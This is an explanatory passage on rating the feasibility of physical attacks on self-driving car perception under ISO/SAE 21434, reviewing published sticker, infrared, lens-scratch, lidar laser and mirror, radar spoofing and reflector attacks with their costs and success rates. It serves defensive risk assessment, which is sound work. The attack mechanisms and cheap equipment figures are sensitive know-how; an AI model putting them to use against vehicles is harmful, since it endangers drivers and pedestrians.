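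The best-known experiment with stop-sign stickers gives some support for the levels in the worked example. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed black and white stickers that looked like graffiti. They searched for one pattern, in colours a printer could reproduce, that worked across images of the sign at different distances and angles and in different light. The classifier misread the sign as the intended class in all the laboratory images and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames from a moving car. The materials were cheap, so almost all the effort went into the computation.

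These results are weaker evidence about production cars, because Eykholt and colleagues built the classifiers themselves and had full access to them. The software also cropped each sign out of the picture before classifying it, whereas a car has to find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested the stickers on standard detectors, which both find and classify signs, and found that the stickers did not fool them. Eykholt and colleagues later extended their method so that it did fool a detector.

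In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the automotive supplier Harman attacked a production car without access to its classifier. They used their own classifiers to compute about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs. To avoid printing them all, they displayed the signs on a television in front of a camera and tested which ones also fooled a different classifier. About 100 did, and they printed some of these at full size and placed them around a test track.

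About 40 per cent of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap, at 30 to 70 kilometres an hour and in varying daylight. Some made the sign-recognition system freeze for about a minute, which Morgulis and colleagues counted as a success. The 40 per cent applies only to signs that had passed the screening, so a randomly chosen pattern would probably succeed less often.

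This is useful evidence for rating the elapsed-time factor. Each sign took one to four minutes to compute, so 1,500 signs took 25 to 100 hours. Printing, screening and driving tests take longer, but a month seems plausible for a team that already has the method. Morgulis and colleagues needed no confidential knowledge because they made many attempts instead.

### Lane markings and posters on the road

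Attacks on lane markings developed in a similar way. According to Morgulis and colleagues, the security laboratory Tencent Keen found that stickers on the road could make a Tesla's software detect a lane that did not exist, but the laboratory had not yet shown this in real driving. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) recounts that Sato and colleagues later designed road patches that made automated lane-centring systems leave their lane before a driver could react. Placing a patch on the road requires more access than putting a sticker on a sign, since the attacker has to work in the traffic lane. A moderate window of opportunity (4) is reasonable, but the extra 3 points would still leave a follower's attack feasibility rating high.

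Two experiments from 2025 show that a follower can't always reuse the printed pattern. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* describes attacks on software that draws a map of the road from camera images as the car drives. The attackers used a printed board one metre square, or a torch that blinded the camera, to make the software misjudge the shape of the road. The equipment was cheap, but they first had to map the test site, then compute the pattern and its position for that scene. A follower would have to repeat this work to attack another junction, so they would score more for time and expertise than with a stop-sign patch.

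The poster in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) lies on the road and makes a camera-based detector report an object that is not there. Such detectors depend on the properties of the camera, so the researchers had to train one for their own camera and scene for the physical test. The result does not show that the same poster would work on a commercial car. In tests on recorded driving scenes, the poster was most effective at 9 to 10 metres, a distance a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers in about 0.7 seconds.

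The size of the print also affects how well a test supports a rating. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports attacks that use patches around the edge of a sign, but its physical tests used A4 paper, which is much smaller than a real sign. These tests support the claim that the pattern survives printing and photography, but they are weak evidence for a rating that assumes a full-size sign and an approaching car.

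### Projected images and the falling cost of equipment

Projection leaves no mark on the sign or road. Ghosh cites an experiment in which researchers manipulated Tesla's driver-assistance system by projecting images onto the road for a fraction of a second. Such attacks used to get most of their rating points for equipment. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a precise infrared projector at tens of thousands of dollars and the cost of earlier laser-based attacks at thousands.

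Zimmer and colleagues replaced the projector with an infrared torch and a printed film, for less than $50. People can't see the pattern, but a camera without an infrared filter can. The researchers report success rates of up to 100 per cent in some conditions, including from a vehicle moving at up to 30 kilometres an hour, and say the attack takes a few tens of seconds to deploy. It can also make a classifier output a particular wrong sign, which the earlier infrared attacks could not do reliably.

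An engineer might have scored a commercial projector as specialised equipment (4) and would now score the torch as standard (0). For a follower with some skill (3) and moderate access (4), the sum falls from 11 to 7. The high band is wide enough to include both sums, so the rating doesn't change even though the equipment costs hundreds of times less. That difference would matter to anyone deciding which attack to prevent first.

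The attack requires a car camera that lets infrared light through, which Zimmer and colleagues consider common because filters cost money and reduce performance in the dark. The attacker must also be able to submit images to the classifier and see its confidence scores, for example through a debugging interface. The first attacker may need restricted or confidential knowledge to find such an interface, and difficult access to use it. Someone who copies a finished film needs neither the knowledge nor the access, if the film works on the same car. Zimmer and colleagues have published their code, which saves later attackers some of the remaining work.

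### Marks on the lens cover

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested scratches instead of stickers. The researchers computed a scratch pattern from a public set of driving images and engraved it on a camera's cover. Without further adjustment, the scratches shifted the software's estimate of the distance to a stationary vehicle. The effect depended heavily on the light. With headlights pointing straight at the camera, glare caused the software to miss the vehicle 100 per cent of the time, compared with 6.1 per cent for a clean cover.

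The first attacker to use scratches needs an expert and perhaps months of work, so the attack scores far more than the 4 points Ghosh gives a simple sticker. A later attacker who copies the scratches may also need an engraving tool, which an engineer might score as specialised equipment (4). With a day's work (0), some skill (3) and moderate access (4), the copied attack would then score 11, which is still rated as high feasibility. The attack-vector method rates the feasibility of both the sticker and the scratches as very low.

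### Tests on production cars

At the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang and colleagues presented the broadest test of published sign attacks on commercial cars. They tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They used patches from three published methods, including that of Eykholt and colleagues, to try to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from the cars. In each test, a car drove past the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in sunny weather. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when it should have.

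The tests covered 30 combinations of car, sign, method and research model used to compute the patch. The attack failed every time in 28 of them and succeeded every time in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent when a patch made for one model was used on another.

The earlier success rates did not predict which patches would work. One of the two successes came from the method of Eykholt and colleagues, which had the lowest reported rate, 18.9 per cent. The method with the highest rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on all four cars, even though its inventors had used it successfully on a commercial car. Both successes were against stop-sign recognition in the same car, and no attack stopped that car from recognising the speed-limit sign.

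Each failure is fairly weak evidence on its own, because an attack that works half the time will still fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. Together, the 28 failures are much stronger evidence, because they are very unlikely all to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is probably too high, because it counts all the sales of the brands concerned, although the team tested only one model from each.

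Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is that cars store the signs they detect. Three of the four cars still registered a sign when they reached its position, although the researchers had shown it for one second and then hidden it for a minute. A patch that hides a sign must therefore work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If the patch has a 90 per cent chance of working at each of ten independent moments, the chance that it works at all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. A pattern that imitates a sign needs to work only once, so even with a 10 per cent chance at each of ten such moments, its chance of success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

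The memory can't be the whole explanation, however, because the one car without it resisted every patch, and the car that failed to recognise stop signs had it. Differences between the cars' neural networks probably matter at least as much, but the manufacturers do not publish those networks.

Attacks that make a car see a false sign have since worked much better than attacks that hide a real one. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that resemble street art or logos but that a car reads as road signs. They tested two commercial cars from leading brands with pictures meant to pass for a 5 km/h limit sign and a "Children Crossing" sign. Over ten passes in each scenario, the cars displayed the false sign 97 per cent of the time.

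A false stop sign computed for one research detector also fooled six others in outdoor tests, with average success rates between 64 and 100 per cent. At night, success against the original detector fell to 47.8 per cent, and the tests on commercial cars took place only on a sunny afternoon. In those tests, an observer in the back seat recorded what appeared on the car's screens, so the results show that the cars recognised the signs, but not that they braked. In a separate simulation with false stop signs, the car stopped every time.

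Ma and colleagues report that their method takes 27 minutes to generate a picture, compared with 47 and 63 minutes for two older methods. This is only computing time, so it understates the elapsed time for a first attacker, who must also invent and test the method. It is more informative for a follower. Ma and colleagues plan to release their code and all the pictures, after which a follower might need a week (1) and some skill (3), for a sum of 4 with unlimited access. Access can be unlimited because the attacker doesn't need a road sign and can put the picture on a billboard, the back of a vehicle or a T-shirt.

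### Which factor should reflect a failed transfer

None of the five factors measures how often an attack works. When a patch succeeds in the laboratory but fails on a car, raising the score for knowledge of the item is right only if the attacker cannot succeed without knowing more about the car's neural network. Morgulis and colleagues succeeded without that knowledge by making many candidates and discarding those that failed.

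Elapsed time is usually the better factor to change. If the transfer rate is low, the attacker has to compute more patterns and make more test drives, and needs a car of the same model to test them on. With a test car as specialised equipment (4), an expert (6), public knowledge (0), easy access to the sign (1) and a month of work (4), the sum is 15, which is medium feasibility. If the search takes six months (17), the sum is 28, which is very low. Because the search time can change the rating this much, the engineer should record how many patterns the estimate assumes and what share of them would work.

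*Beyond Crash* (2026) reports that a patch computed for one driving model worked about as well on a model with a different architecture. However, both models used the same type of network to process images. A commercial car may use a very different one, so the patch may not work as well on it.

For a follower, the engineer can test the attack instead of estimating. The manufacturer of the car that missed the stop signs should rate those two patches for a follower. The rating is then high, because anyone who obtains the files can repeat the attack. Wang and colleagues have reported the problem to that manufacturer. The same patches failed on the only other car in the test that could read stop signs, so its manufacturer can reasonably rate the attack for someone who still has to find a working pattern, and repeat the test when a new method appears or an update changes the neural network.

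Attacks that hide a real sign and attacks that present a false one also need separate ratings. A car that remembers signs is harder to trick into missing a real stop sign but easier to fool with a false one. An engineer who covers both attacks with a single threat scenario for "manipulated traffic signs" would have to give it the higher rating, which could overstate how easily someone can make the car miss a stop sign.

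## Rating attacks on lidar and radar

An attacker can copy a sticker attack with little more than a printer. Copying a laser attack on a lidar takes much more work, because the attacker still has to build a device and keep it pointed at a moving car. However, mirrors and metal reflectors can also mislead lidar and radar, and some of these attacks are nearly as easy to copy as a sticker attack.

### How a laser adds and removes points

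To add an object, the attacker has to time each laser pulse to match the echo it imitates. If a pulse is 10 nanoseconds late, the false point appears 1.5 metres too far away. The attacker also has to know where the lidar is scanning at that moment, because the lidar places the false point in that direction. If the lidar scans in a predictable pattern, the attacker can work this out with a light sensor that detects the lidar's pulses.

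To remove an object, the attacker can overwrite its echoes with stronger pulses, so that its points appear far away or so close that the lidar discards them. This requires the same precise timing. High-frequency removal is cruder and doesn't need that timing. The attacker fires pulses so rapidly that the lidar records points at random distances instead of the real object.

Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats attacks that depend on predicting it. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, sending pulses in pairs with a changing gap and accepting only echoes with the same gap. Manufacturers introduced these features to stop lidars from interfering with one another, but the features also hinder attackers.

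Aiming is difficult at long range. An error of one degree moves the beam about 1.7 metres off target at a distance of 100 metres, and a car at 60 km/h travels almost 17 metres a second. Poor aim affects removal attacks most because they usually have to succeed in several consecutive scans, whereas a false obstacle may trigger hard braking after only a few. In *You Can't See Me* (2022), researchers tracked a car that approached at about 5 km/h from 5 metres away, and imprecise aiming still left part of the obstacle visible in several scans.

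### The laser test at 60 km/h

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, NDSS 2025) reports an attack on a lidar on a much faster car. The roadside device has an infrared camera that finds the lidar by its laser light, and a motor that turns two laser beams towards it. The beams are wide to compensate for small aiming errors. An ordinary camera could no longer find the lidar at 10 metres in an indoor test, while the infrared camera found three models in at least 90 per cent of trials at up to 20 metres.

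The main tests took place on a private road. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian who stood 2 metres to the side of the lane. The laser device was 10 metres from the pedestrian, and the attack began when the car was about 110 metres from the device. Sato and colleagues measured the results from 70 metres before the pedestrian, by which point the car had reached its test speed. They made four runs at each of six speeds.

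The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian during an attack at 60 km/h, and how often it detected the pedestrian without an attack. The Livox Horizon has no pulse fingerprinting, so the researchers used ordinary high-frequency removal. The Hesai AT128 does have fingerprinting, so they used a modified version that fires faster, but only while the lidar is scanning the target.

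| Distance to pedestrian | Livox: missed under attack | Livox: detected normally | Hesai: missed under attack | Hesai: detected normally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |

The Livox result is strong evidence because the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was 20 metres away, which Sato and colleagues give as the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. The attack was no less successful at higher speeds.

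The Hesai test shows no clear effect between 20 and 30 metres, where the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack. The attack seems to have worked farther away. Sato and colleagues attribute the attack's lower success at short range mainly to their device sometimes failing to pick up the lidar's pulses, which it needs to time this version of the attack.

The researchers also attacked a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, it stopped 7 metres before an inflatable mock car. Under the removal attack, it hit the mock car at no more than 5 km/h. In another test, it accelerated to as much as 15 km/h, then stopped for a non-existent wall. The researchers tested high speed and self-driving software only separately, so a crash at 60 km/h is an extrapolation from the two. All the tests used a flat, straight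 road and a lidar at a known height, because the device aims only from side to side.

The device's parts cost about $2,300. The laboratory equipment and laptop that ran it cost another $11,400, although a cheaper signal source would reduce the total to a little over $7,000. A journal version of the study, *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), also covers ways of detecting the attack.

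### Mirrors that mislead a lidar

*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on lidar using mirrors that cost about $60 and need no electronics. A mirror can hide an object by deflecting the lidar's pulses before they reach the object. It can also create a phantom object if a pulse bounces off the mirror, hits another surface and returns by the same route. The lidar calculates the surface's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. If the mirror is 5 metres from the car and reflects a wall 4 metres from the mirror, the wall appears 9 metres away, behind the mirror.

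In the hiding test, a mirror measuring 60 by 40 centimetres stood between a parked car and a traffic cone 4 metres away. The cone disappeared from the lidar data at all four mirror angles. The test did not show that the attack would cause a crash, because the car never drove itself towards the hidden cone. The mirror is itself an obstacle that a camera might detect.

In the phantom test, the car approached an array of mirror tiles at 8 km/h while Autoware analysed its lidar data. With two tiles, the software reported an unknown object. With four, it reported a car with 65 per cent confidence, and with six the confidence rose to 74 per cent. With Autoware in control, the car stopped for the phantom at all three angles tested. At 30 degrees, the phantom appeared late and the car braked abruptly. At 60 degrees, the phantom appeared before the car had begun to turn.

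Yahia and colleagues then fitted equations to their measurements to predict where phantoms would appear, and used these in a driving simulator. In the simulation, the first car braked from about 25 km/h and the car behind hit it. All three mirror arrangements they report led to a collision. The real tests show that a phantom can stop a car moving at walking or jogging pace, but the rear-end collision depends on how the simulation modelled the second car.

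Varying or fingerprinting the pulses offers little protection against mirrors, because the pulses that come back are the lidar's own.

### The same target in four bands

The table rates both attacks against a car that relies on its lidar. The levels are illustrative and do not come from a published assessment.

| Factor | Laser, first attacker | Laser, follower | Mirror, first attacker | Mirror, follower |
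|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 6 months: 17 | Up to 1 month: 4 | Up to 1 month: 4 | Up to 1 week: 1 |
| Specialist expertise | Multiple experts: 8 | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Bespoke: 7 | Bespoke: 7 | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
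| Sum and rating | 36, very low | 21, low | 18, medium | 8, high |

The first person to build the laser device needs to understand optics, electronics and image recognition. A follower can use the published design but still has to assemble and adjust the device. The first person to use mirrors needs a lidar to see what effect the mirrors have. A follower can start from the published angles and adapt them to another site in a few days. All four attackers have the same access, so their ratings differ only because of time, expertise and equipment.

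The laser follower's rating is sensitive to the equipment score. Sato and colleagues used only parts that anyone can order, and Breier and Hou class oscilloscopes and electromagnetic pulse generators as specialised equipment, not bespoke. If the laser device also counts as specialised (4), the sum falls to 18 and the rating rises to medium. But a follower who needs six weeks instead of a month scores 34, a rating of very low. The mirror follower's rating is more stable. Only difficult access (10) would raise the sum to 14 and lower the rating to medium.

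The attack-vector method does not capture this difference. Neither attacker touches the lidar or connects to a network, so an engineer who applies "physical", "local" or "adjacent" consistently will give both attacks the same rating. It would be worse to call the laser attack adjacent because it sends a signal, and the mirror attack physical because someone puts an object by the road. The harder laser attack would then be rated medium and the easier mirror attack very low. CVSS can separate them if both count as local, because the mirror attack could then be rated medium for its low complexity and the laser attack low for its high complexity. If both count as physical, both are rated very low.

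The rating points do not measure how well either attack works on a particular car. In tests on two stationary lidar models with fingerprinting, ordinary high-frequency removal erased at most about 20 per cent of the lidar points, while the modified version erased at least 96 per cent. The modified attack needs an extra light receiver costing about $36, which would not change any level in the table. An engineer could therefore give a lidar with fingerprinting the same feasibility rating as one without it, even though the defence limits the simpler attack. Recording which version of the attack the rating covers would make this difference clear.

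The ratings don't make the two attacks interchangeable. For a threat scenario involving a false obstacle at a junction, the mirror attack determines the rating because it is the easiest path. The laser test is much better evidence for a missed pedestrian at 60 km/h, since none of these studies used a mirror to hide a pedestrian from a fast-moving car.

An attacker could also implant dormant malware in a lidar and later activate it with a light signal, as *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2026) demonstrated. This is a supply-chain path and needs its own rating.

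### False radar echoes

To create a false object, an attacker can imitate the radar's chirps, but the copy has to rise in frequency at the same rate and arrive at the right time. A timing error of one microsecond moves the object by 150 metres. The attacker can also hide a real object by overwhelming the receiver, but Zhang and colleagues note that this takes a strong signal and becomes harder with distance. Making an object appear to move requires a continuous series of false signals.

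Another type of device sends the radar's own chirp back with a small change in frequency. In the earlier example, the chirp rises by 20 megahertz per microsecond, so a device 30 metres away would normally produce a frequency difference of 4 megahertz. If the device adds 2.7 megahertz, the radar calculates a distance of about 50 metres. The attacker doesn't have to generate a matching chirp, but has to know how steeply the radar's chirp rises to control where the false object appears. If the chirp rose twice as fast, the same change in frequency would move the object by only 10 metres. mmSpoof, a 2023 attack on car radar, uses an active array of reflectors to create false objects.

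*RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey of attacks on radio sensing, explains that many earlier spoofing methods required the attacker to know the radar's settings precisely or to synchronise with it. MadRadar, one of the systems it covers, instead estimates an unknown radar's settings in real time. It can add false objects, and remove real ones or shift their apparent position.

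Suppose an attacker reproduces a published transmitter attack to make a car brake for a false vehicle. Using illustrative levels again, this attacker needs up to a month (4), expert skill (6), moderate access to the roadside (4) and specialised radio equipment (4). If the method also requires confidential settings (7), the sum is 25 and the feasibility is very low. If the device can measure the settings itself, knowledge of the item scores 0 and the sum falls to 18, which is medium. If that device has to be specially made, equipment scores 7 instead of 4 and the sum is 21, which is low. The attacker who first developed the method might have needed six months to build a device that works on unknown radars, which gives a sum of at least 31 and a rating of very low.

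*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (2026) reports a similar change for a different attack. A version that needs no model of the vehicle scores 8 points and is rated high. A version that relies on confidential design data scores 21 points and is rated low. Confidential knowledge accounts for only 7 of the 13 extra points, so other factors must differ too.

An engineer should be cautious about scoring a radar's settings as confidential. The manufacturer may not publish them, but anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up the radar's chirps. An attacker can also buy the same model and measure it at leisure. Settings that can be measured in these ways are effectively public, and the work of measuring them should be scored under time, expertise and equipment.

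### Reflectors and absorbers

Passive objects avoid this problem because they reflect or absorb whatever the radar sends. According to Zhang and colleagues, tags made from metamaterials, whose structure controls how they reflect radio waves, can create false objects or hide real ones. Attackers can also calculate where to put small patches on an object so that a neural network fails to detect it in the radar data.

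TileMask, a 2023 attack on object detection in car radar, also uses passive reflection. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026) cites TileMask and extends research on false signals to metasurfaces, which are thin engineered surfaces that control reflected waves.

If someone publishes a reflector design that works on the target radar, an attacker who copies it might need a week (1), some skill (3) and moderate access (4). The sum is 8 with standard equipment and 12 if the reflector requires specialised manufacturing (4). Attack feasibility is high in both cases. As with adversarial patches, an attacker who has to recalculate the design for another radar needs more time and expertise.

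Randomising the chirps makes it harder for an attacker to predict what to transmit, but it is unlikely to stop an attack that uses an object to reflect them. A manufacturer that adds this defence has good reason to raise the points for transmitter attacks but should leave the points for reflector attacks unchanged until it has tested the defence against a reflector.

It is less certain whether either attack affects the car's driving. Zhang and colleagues' graphs of how errors spread show transmitter attacks reaching object detection only when the car relies on radar alone. The passive attack that creates false readings requires radar to dominate the combined data. Some driver-assistance functions may meet these conditions, so the engineer has to check each function that uses the radar.

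### Deceiving two sensors at once

A car that combines camera and lidar data might ignore an object that only one sensor detects. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) proposed making both sensors report the same false object. In their design, one device projects an infrared pattern for the camera while another injects matching points into the lidar data.

They edited recordings from KITTI, a public collection of driving data, instead of building either device. For each phantom, they added a picture of a car or pedestrian to the camera image and matching points to the lidar data, 20 to 40 metres ahead of the vehicle. The detection software accepted 176 of 200 false cars and 166 of 200 false pedestrians, or 85.5 per cent overall.

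The result shows that the software accepts false data once the data are in place, but it is little evidence that an attacker could put them there. Khan and Hasan took their phantoms from real objects in other recordings, and a laser might not reproduce such detailed shapes. The two devices would also have to place their signals in the same spot within tens of milliseconds of each other, and keep doing so as the car moved. Khan and Hasan did not test the false lidar points without the camera image, so their experiment can't show how much the image helped.

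Needing two devices raises the attack potential. If someone publishes a working version, an attacker copying it might need a month (4), multiple experts (8), restricted knowledge of how the car aligns its camera and lidar (3), moderate access (4) and multiple bespoke devices (9). The sum is 28, a very low feasibility rating, compared with 21 for the laser alone. For the first attacker, the second sensor doesn't change the rating, because the laser attack alone already scores 36. The engineer should score the combined attack once rather than add the sums for two separate attacks, because the attacker can use the same roadside position for both.

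However, one device is sometimes enough to deceive two sensors. Zhang and colleagues describe an object shaped to mislead both camera and lidar. If someone releases a design that works on the target car, another attacker who copies it with a specialised 3D printer (4), a week (1), some skill (3) and moderate access (4) scores 12, which is a high feasibility rating. Another attack they review manipulates only the lidar, but makes its data dominate the combined result. Adding a second lidar may not help much either. Sato and colleagues point out that lidars on the same car usually cover different areas to avoid interference, so an attacker may have to deceive only the one facing the target.

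How the car resolves disagreements between its sensors also matters. If it brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker needs to deceive only one sensor to stop it but both to hide a pedestrian. If it brakes only when both agree, the reverse is true. Real systems usually weigh the sensors in more complicated ways, but a rule that makes one attack harder can make the other easier. Yahia and colleagues argue that a car may brake for a mirror phantom even if the camera detects nothing, because cameras also miss real obstacles in poor light.

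An engineer should therefore add points for a second sensor only if the attacker has to deceive it in that threat scenario. For a false obstacle, the engineer can test this by giving the car's software false lidar data with normal camera images. If the car still brakes, the camera has not made the attack harder.

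## Whether a feasible attack is a likely one

The attack feasibility rating in ISO/SAE 21434 measures how easily someone can carry out an attack, not how likely anyone is to try. Dropping a brick from a motorway bridge takes no skill or special equipment, but very few people do it. Most people have no motive, and those who do may fear being caught. None of the standard's three example rating methods scores motive or fear of being caught.

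They also leave out the attacker's alternatives. A person who wants cars to miss a stop sign can unscrew it, which also works against human drivers. A computed sticker appeals mainly to someone who wants the software to fail without people noticing anything wrong.

Leaving motive out of the rating is defensible, because a manufacturer can test how long an attack takes but can't measure how many people want to attack its cars. Past frequency is also a poor guide when attackers can change their behaviour as soon as someone publishes a new method. But the standard calculates risk from feasibility and impact, while other kinds of risk assessment use probability instead of feasibility, so readers can easily mistake a high feasibility rating for a prediction that the attack is likely.

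### Scoring the chance that someone will use an attack

The feasibility rating leaves out the likelihood that someone will use an attack in real life. Chakraborty and Chen (2024) tried to estimate this likelihood, which they call "daily-life risk", in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*. They surveyed 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 on physical attacks against perception systems and sorted the attacks into eight types. Two of these have not come up so far: sound that disturbs a camera's image stabiliser, and electromagnetic interference that disrupts a lidar's timing circuits. None of the eight types clearly covers a radar transmitter, although the survey's scope included radar spoofing.

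Chakraborty and Chen's main example is a laser rig made up of a function generator, an oscilloscope, an amplifier, a laser diode, lenses, a camera tracking system and several other parts. It costs about $10,000, is hard to carry, and is visible to everyone on the street. They argue that a real attacker is therefore less likely to choose it, despite its high success rate in experiments.

They propose seven metrics:

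- the attacker's knowledge of the system
- effectiveness, usually the success rate
- robustness to changes in weather, light and other conditions
- deployability, meaning how little effort and skill the attack takes to set up
- stealthiness
- the attacker's cost
- evaluation level, meaning whether researchers tested a component, a simulation or a whole vehicle.

For each metric *R*, the analyst estimates *P*(*A* | *R*), the likelihood that an attacker would use attack *A* given its level on that metric. The risk score is the product of these values:

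Risk(*A*) = *P*(*A* | *R*₁) × *P*(*A* | *R*₂) × … × *P*(*A* | *R*ₙ)

For their first assessment, Chakraborty and Chen scored only deployability, stealthiness and cost. They gave 1 to the level that suits the attacker best, 2/3 to the middle level and 1/3 to the worst, so a cheap attack gets 1 for cost.

| Attack type | Risk score | Deployability | Stealthiness | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
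| Printed image of a road object | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch | 0.67 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Camouflage coating | 0.44 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3D object | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 0.07 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Projection, laser or infrared light, and sound (each) | 0.04 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The printed image in the first row is an ordinary picture of a person or a car, which a camera may mistake for a real one. An attacker can pass it off as a roadside advertisement. A patch scores lower only because its noise-like pattern looks suspicious. A camouflage coating also looks suspicious, and it takes more work because it has to cover the whole object.

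The scores are based on judgement, not incident counts. Chakraborty and Chen call their values subjective and say that finding the actual ones would require a user study. The scores are not probabilities either, despite the notation. If they were, a score of 1 would mean that someone is certain to use the attack. Multiplying the separate likelihoods also does not give the combined one, even if the metrics are independent. So a patch's score of 0.67 does not mean that it is twice as likely as a 3D object, which scores 0.33.

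The order of the attacks is more informative than their scores, at least at the two ends, because printed material comes first and bulky equipment last under almost any reasonable scoring. The middle of the order is less certain. If the cost of a 3D object were rated medium instead of high, it would tie with the patch for second place. Leaving out effectiveness also favours the patch. Wang and colleagues tested published sign patches on production cars, and the patches failed in 28 of 30 combinations. A low effectiveness score would cut the patch's score from 0.67 to 0.22.

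Deployability and cost also overlap heavily with the expertise and equipment factors of attack potential. Stealthiness adds the chance that someone will notice the attacker, but the score leaves out motive, so it is closer to a second estimate of feasibility than to a forecast of whether an attack will happen.

Later experiments have made some of the 2024 scores out of date. The infrared torch and printed film that Zimmer and colleagues described in 2025 cost less than $50. If its deployability and stealthiness were rated medium, that attack would score 0.44, the same as the camouflage coating, instead of 0.04. The $60 mirrors that Yahia and colleagues used against lidar would probably count as a 3D object, but with a low cost. The laser attack has changed less, since the version that Sato and colleagues tested in 2025 still needed more than $7,000 of equipment.

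### How close the attacks have come to public roads

*A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Grosse and Alahi, 2024) reviews over 170 papers on attacks against the vehicle's AI components, from perception to control. The attacks include misleading inputs, backdoors (hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training), privacy breaches and copying a model without permission. It introduces qualitative measures of exposure and severity to judge what the attacks mean in practice.

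Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that security evaluations need to be more realistic, and that researchers should spread their attention more evenly across sensors, types of attacker and types of attack. They also want more work on whole systems and on whether an attack on one model transfers to another. The same gaps make it hard to convert a laboratory result into a feasibility rating. The measures in their review do not provide that rating, and they note that the review is not a complete TARA.

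Grosse and Alahi also contributed to a study that ranks attacks by how close they have come to real traffic. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, use four levels:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| I | The attack works on a type of AI that vehicles use, but on an unrelated task such as face detection |
| II | It works on a relevant task, such as classifying traffic signs |
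| III | It works on a vehicle or a similar testbed |
| IV | It has affected a vehicle on the road |

Fernández Llorca and colleagues list seven examples of misleading inputs. Four are at level II, and one, altered traffic signs, is at level III. The other two come from reports of real incidents, including a Tesla's collision with a truck, but they consider the causes benign or probably benign. They knew of no incident in which someone had poisoned a vehicle's training data.

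As of January 2026, there was still no recorded attack that directly targeted a vehicle's onboard AI, according to *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026). This risk assessment came from the NIS Cooperation Group, which brings together EU member states, the European Commission and ENISA. National experts nevertheless considered such attacks plausible. They rated adversarial techniques as critical in impact and medium in likelihood, the highest combination given to any of the 107 risks assessed.

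That "medium" is an explicit rating of likelihood, which ISO/SAE 21434 does not require, but it too rests on expert judgement. The experts generally scored risks to the sensors themselves lower, partly because the group attributes the harm from manipulated sensor inputs to errors in the software that processes them. The scores for "sensing systems" alone therefore understate the group's concern about stickers and false lidar points.

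### One network flaw or many stickers

The best argument for rating network attacks above physical ones is that they can reach far more vehicles, whereas a sticker on a road sign affects only the cars that pass it. The NIS Cooperation Group recounts that in 2015 researchers remotely manipulated the steering and brakes of an unmodified car, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

A rough calculation shows the difference in scale. Suppose 5,000 cars a day pass a stop sign altered with a sticker, 2 per cent of them are a vulnerable model, and the sticker stays up for ten days. Vulnerable cars then pass the sign 1,000 times, although many of these passes will be by the same commuters. An attacker would need 1,400 such signs to reach 1.4 million encounters. Most encounters would also be harmless, because harm requires crossing traffic at the wrong moment.

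The gap narrows if many cars on the same streets run the same software. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, issued a recall after several of its cars drove past ramp closures. Nobody had attacked these cars, but the recall shows that thousands of vehicles can share a weakness in how they handle a road scene. If vulnerable cars made up 20 per cent of the traffic instead of 2, they would pass the altered sign 10,000 times. The sign's design can also spread as quickly as the code for a network attack, since both are files that anyone can download.

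Someone still has to go out and put up each sticker, at the risk that a passer-by or a camera will record it. The argument from scale is right on this point, because the spread of a sticker attack depends on how many people are willing to do this, while one person can repeat a network attack thousands of times.

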